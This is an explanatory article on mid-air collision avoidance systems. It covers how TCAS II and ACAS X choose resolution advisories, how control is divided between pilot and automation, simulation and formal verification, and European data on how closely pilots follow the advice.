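# Mid-air collision avoidance: how control is divided between pilot and automation

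## What does a collision avoidance system do, and who can fly the manoeuvre?

A mid-air collision avoidance system is onboard equipment that detects nearby aircraft, works out whether a collision is imminent and selects a manoeuvre to avoid it. Airliners have carried such systems in regular service since 1990. On most airliners the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, but on some Airbus types the autopilot can fly it. Some systems for US fighters take control without the pilot's approval. An uncrewed aircraft may have to manoeuvre by itself, because its pilot is on the ground and controls it over a radio link.

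### The last of three layers

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of protection that keep aircraft apart. First, airspace designers and flight planners separate traffic before takeoff, for instance by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. During flight, air traffic controllers issue instructions that keep aircraft apart, and around airfields without a controller, pilots watch for other aircraft and stay clear of them. Collision avoidance is the final layer, and it acts mainly in the last minute before a would-be collision. It runs independently of the controllers' equipment, so a mistake on the ground does not disable it.

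Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it has to avoid the intruder. The term "intruder" does not imply fault. If both aircraft carry a system, each is the other's intruder.

The ownship finds the intruder mainly by radio. Airliners and a large share of light aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers an interrogation signal with coded information such as the aircraft's identity and altitude. Transponders came into use to help controllers' radar, but TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners must have, also interrogates them, as often as once a second. The delay before the reply gives the intruder's distance, the direction of the reply gives a rough bearing, and the reply itself carries the altitude. The other aircraft needs no new equipment. However, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction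 to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the system gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. If the transponder works but does not report altitude, TCAS II can alert the pilot to nearby traffic but cannot give an instruction to climb or descend.

A newer source is ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which an aircraft reports its own position, usually from satellite navigation. "ADS-B Out" sends the report and "ADS-B In" receives and displays it. The positions are good, but they are self-reported, so a collision avoidance system must still check them against a transponder reply before using them. To detect gliders and ultralights, which may carry no transponder, designers have turned to airborne radar and cameras.

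### Two kinds of advisory, and how engineers score them

TCAS II gives the pilot two kinds of message. A traffic advisory (TA) warns that another aircraft is near, which helps the pilot look for it and get ready, but does not include an instruction to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) tells the pilot to fly a particular escape manoeuvre, which is always vertical, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or levelling off. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one pilot gets an upward RA and the other a downward one.

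A resolution advisory (RA) arrives about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the pilot should begin to respond within five seconds. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, so once the aircraft is climbing steadily, it has 100 feet less separation for every four seconds the pilot delayed.

One hundred feet is also the yardstick by which engineers judge failure. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Designers count these in simulation instead of actual collisions because a computer can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shape of its wings and tail. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a real collision. The standard measure of a system's benefit follows from the count:

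*risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it*

A risk ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a lower ratio is better. Katz and colleagues report modelling work in which TCAS reduced the risk of collision in simulated encounters by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft had it, a ratio of roughly 0.12. When both aircraft had it and both crews were assumed to follow its instructions, the factor was about 62, a ratio near 0.016.

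The ratio is also a net figure. The FAA says TCAS II will cause some near collisions that would not otherwise have happened, while preventing far more. The ratio does not count nuisance activations, which are alerts that crews did not need. Too many of these distract pilots and make them doubt later ones. Designers therefore track alert rates alongside the risk ratio. Improving one tends to worsen the other, because a system that warns earlier and more often will usually catch more of the real threats.

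### How two collisions led to a mandate

Serious work on an airborne system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, but progress was slow. Some early designs had no reliable way to make two aircraft dodge in compatible directions. Others worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would raise too many false alarms near busy airports. They also protected an aircraft only against others carrying the same equipment. The idea of using transponders already in service, which dates from the mid-1970s, removed the need for matching equipment. Two collisions in clear weather over southern California then made the work urgent.

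On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 was approaching San Diego when controllers told its crew about a Cessna 172 ahead. According to the FAA's later account, *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172*, which draws on the cockpit recording, the crew reported the traffic in sight and accepted a clearance to keep clear of it visually. They then lost sight of it, assumed it had passed behind them, and never clearly told the controllers they had lost it. A computer at the approach control facility raised a conflict alert, but the controller there believed the jet's crew could see the Cessna, so he did not pass the alert to the tower, which was by then handling the jet. The aircraft collided seconds later, killing all 137 people on board and seven on the ground.

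On 31 August 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 under radar control struck a Piper PA-28 over Cerritos, near Los Angeles. The Piper had strayed into controlled airspace without clearance. The controller said he never saw it on his display, and his facility had no automated alert that could catch the conflict. Visibility was 14 miles, but investigators found no sign that either pilot had tried to evade. The collision killed 67 people in the aircraft and 15 on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had named the crew's failure to keep visual separation as the probable cause at San Diego, but for Cerritos it named the limits of the air traffic control system, with the limits of "see and avoid" as a contributing factor.

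In December 1987, Congress passed a law requiring TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline it later moved to the end of 1993. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) put the law into effect. Many airlines and foreign authorities had asked for more time or for international standards first, but the FAA replied that the law gave it no discretion. A companion rule required altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports. Without them, TCAS II could not have issued RAs against much of the light traffic there.

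The same document reports that United Airlines flew two equipped aircraft for 2,066 hours and logged 933 TAs and 68 RAs, or about one RA every 30 hours. Collisions were far rarer than that even in the 1980s, so nearly all of those RAs must have occurred in encounters that would have ended harmlessly anyway. Later versions of the software cut the number of unnecessary alerts, but nearly all RAs still occur in such encounters, and a pilot who obeys one will almost never learn whether it was needed.

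Worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the collision rate fell by a factor of nearly one hundred. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at present traffic levels. US general aviation, mostly private and light aircraft, has one per 4 million flight hours, a rate about 160 times higher.

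The gap is not all due to TCAS II. Light aircraft fly more often by visual rules, are concentrated near airports and mostly lack collision avoidance equipment, while airliners also benefited from better radar and procedures over the same decades. The jet figure is also based on only a handful of accidents. Still, the comparison shows how much risk remains where pilots depend on their eyes.

### Four stages, three of them automated

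Collision avoidance involves several functions, and a designer can automate each of them fully, partly or hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. They also cautioned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A pilot who no longer searches for the threat, for example, must judge the information a machine provides about it.

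*知覚・状況理解・行為選択・行為実行の自動化* (Inagaki, 2018) describes TCAS in four stages: perception, situation understanding, action selection and action execution. TCAS gathers information by interrogating nearby aircraft and receiving their replies. Its computer then tests whether an intruder is, or soon will be, too close in both distance and altitude, and reports the result as a traffic advisory (TA). A further calculation, which differs greatly between TCAS II and its successor ACAS X, chooses the escape manoeuvre, and TCAS issues it as a resolution advisory (RA). Except on some aircraft types, such as the Airbus A350, the automation stops there because TCAS cannot move the controls.

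Inagaki traces the choice to leave the manoeuvre to the pilot to human-centred automation, the principle that a person should have the final decision. A computer ranks manoeuvres using only the information and criteria built into it, so someone has to judge whether its top choice suits the actual situation and must have the power to do something else. One example is a resolution advisory (RA) to descend when the aircraft is already very low.

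That argument has force, but less here than in most of the cockpit. When both aircraft have coordinated their RAs, a pilot who manoeuvres against the RA may fly into the path the intruder has been told to take. IATA, the airlines' trade association, therefore tells crews to disengage the autopilot and follow the RA promptly unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond has in effect taken responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

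People may also fail to carry out an escape properly after deciding on it. Inagaki's example is a collision with terrain. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted at once to a ground proximity warning, pulled up and applied full thrust, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, the panels on the wings that they had raised to lose height. The aircraft hit a mountain near the summit. A computer could easily have recognised that the speed brakes conflicted with the climb and retracted them. Automating only the execution of the pilots' correct decision might have saved them.

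An aircraft can fly an escape manoeuvre automatically and still yield to a pilot who takes the controls, so whether to automate the manoeuvre and whether to let the pilot override it are separate design choices. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) objected on these grounds to an international definition of an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow" a pilot to intervene, and proposed "does not require" instead.

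### When control changes hands

The automation's share of control can also change during a flight, whether by a fixed rule, by circumstance or by the human's choice. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, consider whether and when to transfer control to be the field's central problem. Handing a decision to a person makes sense if the person has better judgement, but it interrupts them, and they may not answer in time or at all. Their test system helped a research group to reschedule meetings and order lunch, where a late answer was only inconvenient. In the last half-minute before a collision there may be no time to ask again, so methods for computing a handover have to account for the harm delay can cause.

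When TCAS II is flown by hand, the division of control is fixed, because the computer always advises and the pilot always flies. With the Airbus function AP/FD TCAS, either the autopilot or the pilot can fly the manoeuvre. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes the autopilot flying the climb or descent while the crew monitors it. The reference article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* adds that, with the autopilot off, the pilot flies the resolution advisory (RA) by following the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Who flies therefore depends on whether the crew had the autopilot on before the alert. Auto ACAS, an experimental US fighter system, takes control when it calculates that almost no time is left to escape, and gives control back afterwards. Uncrewed aircraft carry detect and avoid (DAA) equipment because no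 pilot is on board to look out for other aircraft. Their remote pilots can normally fly the avoidance manoeuvre, but if the radio link fails, the aircraft may have to fly it alone.

| Arrangement | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory only (TCAS II flown by hand) | TCAS II, with the pilot also looking out | TCAS II selects the RA; the pilot decides whether to follow it | The pilot, with the autopilot off | The pilot, by not following the RA |
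| Autopilot flies the advisory (AP/FD TCAS) | TCAS II, with the pilot also looking out | TCAS II selects the RA; the crew monitors | The autopilot if engaged, otherwise the pilot using the flight director | The pilot, by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand |
| Automation takes control (Auto ACAS) | The fighter's system | The system, including the moment to take over | The system, through the flight controls | The pilot |
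| Remote pilot with automatic backup (uncrewed aircraft with DAA) | DAA equipment, which shows the traffic to the remote pilot | The remote pilot for early avoidance; the equipment selects any RA | The remote pilot, or the aircraft itself if it has automatic avoidance | The remote pilot, while the radio link works |

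## How does an airliner's system choose the manoeuvre it advises?

TCAS II picks a manoeuvre by working through a series of rules. Its successor, ACAS X, picks from nearly the same list of manoeuvres by looking up a score for each one in a table that engineers computed in advance. The TCAS II rules allow for one pilot response time, five seconds, while the ACAS X table allows for pilots who respond sooner, later or not in time.

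### The TCAS II rules, step by step

Every second, TCAS II projects the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines at constant speed and calculates when they would be closest. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the two tests an intruder must meet before the crew receives a resolution advisory (RA).

The range test checks whether the aircraft are close together or soon will be. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left, but this can mislead when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another. Two aircraft 0.6 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots have 108 seconds left by that method, yet a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore shortens the distance before dividing:

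*modified time = (range − D² ÷ range) ÷ closing speed*

D is a safety distance that depends on altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet it is 0.55 nautical miles, which reduces the time in the slow overtake to 17 seconds. The threshold for an RA at that altitude is 25 seconds, so the intruder meets this condition for an RA. The correction makes hardly any difference for two jets meeting head-on from several miles away. The threshold rises from 15 seconds at the lowest altitudes where TCAS II gives RAs to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. A further filter suppresses the RA if the aircraft will clearly miss each other horizontally, but it switches off when either aircraft manoeuvres, because the projected miss distance is then unreliable.

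The altitude test checks whether the aircraft are within about 600 feet of each other vertically, or will reach the same height within the time threshold. If the ownship is level, the time threshold is shorter (20 seconds instead of 25 in the same altitude band). This gives a climbing or descending intruder time to level off as its controller intended, and means the aircraft changing height tends to get the RA first. EUROCONTROL reports that only one of two TCAS aircraft receives an RA in 80% of cases, and both do in 16%. Similar tests with wider limits trigger a traffic advisory (TA).

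Once an intruder has passed both tests, TCAS II chooses whether to advise a climb or a descent. It projects a path for its own aircraft in each direction at 1,500 feet per minute. Each path assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and that the aircraft then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until it reaches that rate. TCAS II normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. If that path would cross the intruder's altitude, TCAS II chooses the other direction, provided it gives enough separation without crossing.

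After choosing a direction, up or down, the system picks the weakest advisory that gives enough vertical separation, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft needs 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute or descend at 2,500. The first two would leave less than 400 feet, so the system advises descending at 1,500. A weaker manoeuvre keeps the aircraft closer to its assigned altitude, and so farther from any traffic the controller has placed above or below it.

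TCAS II keeps recalculating after it issues a resolution advisory (RA). If the aircraft are not separating as projected, it can increase the advised vertical rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse the RA from a climb to a descent. If they already have enough vertical separation, it can weaken the RA to "level off". For a stronger or reversed RA, the pilot should begin the change within two and a half seconds and accelerate at a third of gravity, instead of the quarter used for an initial RA.

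### What a late response costs

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and are 25 seconds from closest approach. One crew receives a resolution advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The other aircraft has no TCAS and stays level. Accelerating upward at 0.25 g (about 8 feet per second squared), the first aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the target rate and gains 39 feet in that time. The rest of the separation comes from the steady climb that follows.

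| | Pilot responds after 5 seconds | Pilot responds after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Height gained while accelerating | 39 feet in 3.1 seconds | 39 feet in 3.1 seconds |
| Height gained in the steady climb | 422 feet in 16.9 seconds | 297 feet in 11.9 seconds |
| Separation at closest approach | about 460 feet | about 335 feet |

TCAS II aims for 350 feet of separation in this altitude band. The prompt pilot comfortably exceeds this, and the slower one falls just short. Both keep well over 100 feet of separation, the threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With the intruder exactly level, the pilot could wait 19 seconds and still clear that threshold.

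But the intruder may not stay level. If it starts a gentle climb of 500 feet per minute when the RA appears, it will be 208 feet higher at closest approach. The prompt pilot then has about 250 feet of separation, and the slow pilot about 130. TCAS II would probably strengthen the RA as the separation shrank, but the pilot would have even less time to respond to this second instruction.

If the other aircraft also has TCAS II and its pilot descends promptly, the 460 feet doubles to about 920. If its pilot instead makes the same climb, the separation is close to zero. The two units must therefore coordinate their directions before either pilot manoeuvres.

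### How two aircraft agree on directions

Each aircraft's transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the lower address leads. Its TCAS II selects an RA first and sends the other aircraft a short message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The follower may then choose any RA in the permitted direction. If the two units still select incompatible directions, the follower reverses. Katz and colleagues note that the aircraft could in principle share all their measurements and compute the best pair of manoeuvres jointly. That would take more communication and computing and cause difficulties when the measurements were uncertain. The leader-follower scheme is simpler but performs somewhat less well.

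Modelled collision risk falls 62-fold when both aircraft are equipped and 8-fold when only one is. The 62-fold reduction depends on this coordination and on both crews responding to their RAs. Radar recordings show that crews vary a good deal in how quickly and strongly they respond.

A pilot who flies against an RA can undo the agreement. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed its RA to descend. The other crew's RA was to climb, but a controller told them to descend and they did. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. According to EUROCONTROL, the software then in use, version 7.0, did not reverse an RA in such a vertical chase while the converging aircraft remained within 100 feet of each other vertically. The current version, 7.1, can detect that one aircraft is not complying and reverse the RA for the pilot who is. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed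 since the first RA and at least four remain before closest approach. An earlier reversal would not give the other pilot a fair chance to comply, and a later one would leave little time to act on it.

The FAA describes another correction in version 7.1. Older versions gave the instruction "adjust vertical speed", and crews sometimes increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it. The instruction is now "level off", which is easier to understand but can require a larger change in vertical speed than is needed to avoid the other aircraft.

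Engineers found such corrections increasingly hard to make. TCAS II consists of many interacting if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that changing one can alter both collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Even a small revision therefore needs extensive analysis. Meanwhile, traffic grew denser, and rules that had suited 1990s airspace produced more and more nuisance alerts. The FAA has funded work on a replacement since 2009.

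### A table of costs in place of rules

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs.

A state describes the encounter at one moment. For vertical advice it contains five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the RA already in force and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. In a Markov process the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as the current RA. A vertical manoeuvre has little effect on horizontal motion, so the state reduces that motion to a single number, the time remaining. Otherwise the table would be far too large.

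The actions are the available RAs, plus the option of giving none. The transition probabilities describe where each action may lead a second later. In this model the intruder may accelerate up or down at random, whereas TCAS II projects a single straight path for it. Each state therefore has many possible successors, some more likely than others. The probabilities also account for uncertainty in how the pilot will respond.

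Designers assign a cost to each event they want the system to avoid. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a prototype in which a near mid-air collision (NMAC) cost 1, a first alert 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthened resolution advisory (RA) 0.009. Each second without an alert earned a credit of one millionth, so that the system would tend to end an RA once the danger was over. With these numbers, an alert is justified if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Setting the costs is therefore a value judgement about how many unneeded alerts are acceptable to prevent one NMAC. For the production system, engineers spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the costs and logic and testing the result in simulation.

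A computer then fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest horizontal approach. With no time left there is nothing to decide. The cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the computer takes each state and each action, finds the probability of every possible next state and averages the costs of those states. It adds the cost of the action itself and stores the total. It then repeats the process for two seconds out, three seconds out and so on, always assuming that the cheapest action will follow at every later step:

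*Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)*

Here *Jₖ(s, a)* is the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* with *k* seconds left. *C* is the immediate cost, and *T* is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over all the actions *a′* available in each. This method is called dynamic programming. The 2011 prototype worked back 39 seconds. Its smaller version had about 472,000 vertical states, and computing the vertical costs took two and a half minutes.

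In one simulated encounter from the same work, the table gave an expected cost of 0.044 for a descent, 0.055 for a climb and 0.046 for no RA yet. Descending had the lowest expected cost, so the pilot received a descend RA. The margin over waiting was small because the system could still issue an RA a second later. With the prototype's advice, the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II gave its descend RA six seconds later than the prototype, and the aircraft had an NMAC.

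The completed table includes periods of waiting, although nobody writes a rule for them. Katz and colleagues show one for two level aircraft at nearly the same height with plenty of time left. The intruder might drift up or down, and an RA given too early could send the ownship the wrong way, so waiting until the intruder's movement is clearer carries the lowest penalty. Another occurs just before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent. The table recommends no alert there because one would add a penalty without changing the outcome.

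### Weighing what the sensors cannot tell

The table gives a cost for each exact state, but sensors never measure the state exactly. For example, an intruder may report its height only to the nearest 25 feet, and the system has to estimate its vertical speed from a series of these reports. TCAS II uses a single best estimate and withholds the RA if the track is too uncertain.

ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability. If there is a 70% chance that the intruder is descending and a 30% chance that it is level, the computer looks up an action's penalty score for both cases and averages the two in those proportions. It does this for every action and picks the one with the lowest average. The 2011 prototype used a similar weighting to handle uncertainty in the horizontal time remaining.

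During flight, the computer can add costs for factors that the designers left out of the table. One cost discourages descents close to the ground. Another, which is very high, applies to any direction that the leading aircraft has ruled out, and this lets ACAS X use the same coordination messages as TCAS II. When there are several intruders, the computer finds each manoeuvre's highest cost against any one of them, then picks the manoeuvre for which that cost is lowest.

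EUROCONTROL points out that although ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses probabilities, it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Pilots see familiar displays and should respond as they do with TCAS II. On average, the alerts come within three seconds of those from TCAS II, but the difference can be larger in a particular encounter. Versions for uncrewed aircraft and helicopters can also advise turns.

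### Designing for a pilot who may not respond

The earliest tables built by this method assumed, like TCAS II, that the pilot always responds after a fixed delay. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead modelled a pilot who has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but one pilot in six responds at once, a third take more than five seconds and about 13% take more than ten. For a changed RA, the chance is one in four per second, which gives an average delay of three seconds.

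The choice of manoeuvre also depends on an assumption about what the pilot does before responding to a changed resolution advisory (RA). In one model, the pilot may ignore all advice until then, while in the other the pilot may keep following the old RA, which is more dangerous if the new one points the opposite way. A table built with the second model recommends reversals in a wider range of situations, because the aircraft may continue in the wrong direction for several seconds.

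During the encounter, the prototype also estimates the probability that the pilot is responding. It updates this estimate each second by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed expected from a responding pilot. In the encounter described above, the estimated probability that the pilot was following the strengthened descent reached 0.95 ten seconds after the pilot began to do so. TCAS II also checks whether the aircraft it is installed on is failing to comply, but it relies on special rules and thresholds. The prototype needs no separate rule because the same probability calculation covers both pilots who comply and pilots who do not.

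The researchers tested three tables and TCAS II on half a million simulated encounters with an unequipped intruder. They ran every system with each kind of pilot.

| Logic | NMACs per million encounters: fixed delay | NMACs per million: variable delay, pilot may ignore a changed RA | NMACs per million: variable delay, pilot may keep following the old RA | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
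| Table built for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 93 | 11.5% |
| Table built for a pilot who may ignore a changed RA | 59 | 72 | 65 | 12.9% |
| Table built for a pilot who may keep following the old RA | 73 | 79 | 67 | 13.0% |
| TCAS II | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |

The fixed-delay table, built for a punctual pilot, did well with such a pilot, but its NMAC rate rose by 142% with one kind of variable pilot and by 61% with the other. The TCAS II rate also roughly doubled. The table built for a pilot who may ignore a changed RA had almost the same NMAC rate as the fixed-delay table when the pilot was punctual. Its rate was about half that of the fixed-delay table with the variable pilot it was built for, and about 30% lower with the other. However, the number of encounters with an alert rose by roughly one-eighth.

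That seems a good trade, but the standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so some of the smaller differences between the two variable-delay tables may be noise. The simulations also had perfect sensors. The three tables strengthened their RAs roughly three to five times as often as TCAS II did, although the researchers say that different costs would lower this rate.

The pilot model is also limited because it assumes that a pilot who has ignored an RA for 15 seconds is just as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard it. In a real cockpit, 15 seconds of inaction may mean that the crew has seen the other aircraft and decided not to manoeuvre. Still, a varying delay is closer to the radar recordings than a fixed one, and ACAS X uses a model of this kind.

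### Testing against encounters that almost never happen

Real near collisions are too rare and too dangerous to be the main test of a collision avoidance system, so engineers generate artificial ones. They fit statistical models to radar recordings, including one set that covers nine months of flights over much of the continental United States. One part of a model sets realistic starting conditions, such as higher speeds at higher altitudes, and another changes the aircraft's motion second by second. The models generate the two aircraft's paths together when the aircraft are in contact with controllers, because a controller's instructions link the paths, and separately when the aircraft are flying by visual rules.

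Most random encounters are harmless, so estimating a very low probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) directly could take billions of simulation runs. Engineers instead sample dangerous encounters more often than they would naturally occur, then correct the result for that bias.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison between TCAS II and a late version of ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17%, 20% and 54% on three sets of simulated encounters. The 54% comes from the smallest set, in which about 4% of encounters ended in an NMAC even with TCAS II. The other two sets contained 6 million and 75 million encounters, so a figure near 20% is probably the better guide. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, accepted ACAS Xa internationally in 2022 in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which also gives a reduction of about 20%.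 On a further set of encounters, ACAS Xa produced 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals. The largest improvement is therefore in nuisance alerts, which had become the main complaint about TCAS II.

Even if the new system does better on average, it can do worse in particular situations. Lee and colleagues searched for these situations with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. Their program controlled the random events in a simulator. It received a large reward for causing an NMAC and a penalty for each unlikely event along the way, so it searched for the most probable sequence of events that would lead to one.

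The program tested an ACAS X prototype in 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. These cases are useful for showing how the system can fail, but they don't give a failure rate, because the starting positions were hazardous and the program was steering the aircraft towards near-collisions. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the resolution advisory was issued but before the pilot responded. One pilot was told to climb while above the intruder but was below it by the time the climb began.

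Near mid-air collisions occurred in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it, but here all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew about it, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

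The researchers then searched for encounters in which only one of the systems failed. Among 27,000 simulated paths in each search, they found 28 NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS II. ACAS X did worse in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents. It tends to alert later than TCAS II, which avoids many unneeded alerts, but this sometimes left too little time to stop a fast climb. In one of the TCAS II failures, the RA came just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so responding to it brought them back together. TCAS II reversed the RA, but the pilots again responded late, and the aircraft crossed three times before the NMAC.

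In all of these searches, the pilots complied perfectly after five seconds, or after three for a changed RA. The failures can therefore happen even when crews obey, but the searches did not test how well ACAS X copes with the irregular pilot responses its designers planned for.

### What a proof can cover

Simulation can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, instead used a computer program to check mathematical proofs of safety. They could not apply this method directly to the whole table, which divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions and would require checking at least half a trillion cases.

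Cleaveland and colleagues proved that certain regions of airspace are safe. If a resolution advisory (RA) keeps the ownship inside such a region, the aircraft cannot have a near mid-air collision under the proof's assumptions. Engineers can then compare the RAs from the table with these regions. Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a two-player game, so their proof also covers an intruder that manoeuvres, even in the worst possible way.

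The guarantee holds only if the intruder's acceleration does not exceed a set maximum, because an intruder that can out-manoeuvre the ownship could always force a collision. The ownship's pilot must also follow the RA with at least the expected acceleration. A proof of this kind can therefore rule out errors in the advice, but it does not cover a crew that ignores the advice.

Flight tests covered practical matters that a model might not capture. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. The aircraft kept a safe distance, so the flights could not measure collision risk, but they let the team check the simulators against real data, hear pilots' opinions of the alerts and find several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic advisories and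 the tracking software.

### Compressing the table into a neural network

The tables can take up a lot of memory. Researchers tried to shrink them by training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to approximate the costs. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such network reduced a table for horizontal manoeuvres from gigabytes to megabytes. However, the network was too slow to complete its calculation every second, which ACAS X requires, so the system kept its lookup tables.

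ACAS X picks the action with the best score, so when a climb and a descent score almost equally, a small error in the network's approximation can reverse the advice. Testing individual inputs cannot rule out such errors at the inputs between them, so researchers developed methods to prove that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the network should always advise an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. The collision avoidance networks were among the first test cases for this kind of verification, which engineers have since applied to other safety-critical systems.

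Cone and colleagues trained a network on simulated encounters without building a table first. It could combine vertical and horizontal manoeuvres in one calculation, whereas a table that did the same would need terabytes of memory. An earlier network of this type had performed less well than the tables, partly because its designers had not tuned its cost function properly. Speed was again an obstacle, as the network took about 41 times as long as the tables to update, and still 11 times as long after the researchers had optimised it.

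### Approval has come before installation

Committees in the United States and Europe published the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, and ICAO accepted the system in 2022. Since March 2025, under a regulation from the European Union (2025), large turbine-powered aeroplanes may carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The regulation does not require operators to replace TCAS II.

In April 2025, EUROCONTROL wrote that it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would begin flying in Europe. Some components still needed regulatory approval, and it was unclear when manufacturers would have equipment for sale. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had TCAS II at that time, and operators are not required to switch. An airline crew that receives an RA in 2026 is therefore still very likely to receive it from TCAS II, which allows a fixed five seconds for the pilot to respond.

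## Do pilots follow the advice, and what happens when they do not?

Pilots fly only about half of resolution advisories (RAs) in the way TCAS II was designed for. They fly most of the others in the right direction, but too slowly or too weakly. In a smaller share of cases, they do nothing or manoeuvre the wrong way. Wrong-way manoeuvres are rare but are the most dangerous response. One led to a near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in 2001, and another to the Überlingen collision in 2002.

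### A year of radar recordings over Europe

When an aircraft receives an RA, its transponder also reports the RA to radar stations on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of these reports from the busy airspace over western and central Europe. The EUROCONTROL study covered more than nine million flight hours and over a million occasions when two aircraft came near each other. In 1,084 of these, at least one crew received an RA.

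The researchers left out RAs that lasted less than eight seconds, because the pilot would hardly have had time to respond. Of the 1,176 first RAs that remained, 65% were instructions to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS II does not take into account that the pilot intends to level off. Another 13% were climb RAs and 10% were descend RAs. Nearly all the rest were only instructions to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the researchers could not score them because the radar message does not include the limits.

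They scored the other RAs in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it would have if the pilot had reacted after the standard five seconds and then accelerated at 0.25 g.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,100 feet per minute when its crew is told to level off. If the pilot responds exactly as TCAS II assumes, the aircraft has been accelerating upward for only three seconds by the eight-second mark. This slows the descent by about 1,450 feet per minute, so the aircraft is still descending at about 650 feet per minute. Method B counts this as following the RA, but Method A does not and may count it as flying the wrong way because the aircraft is still descending.

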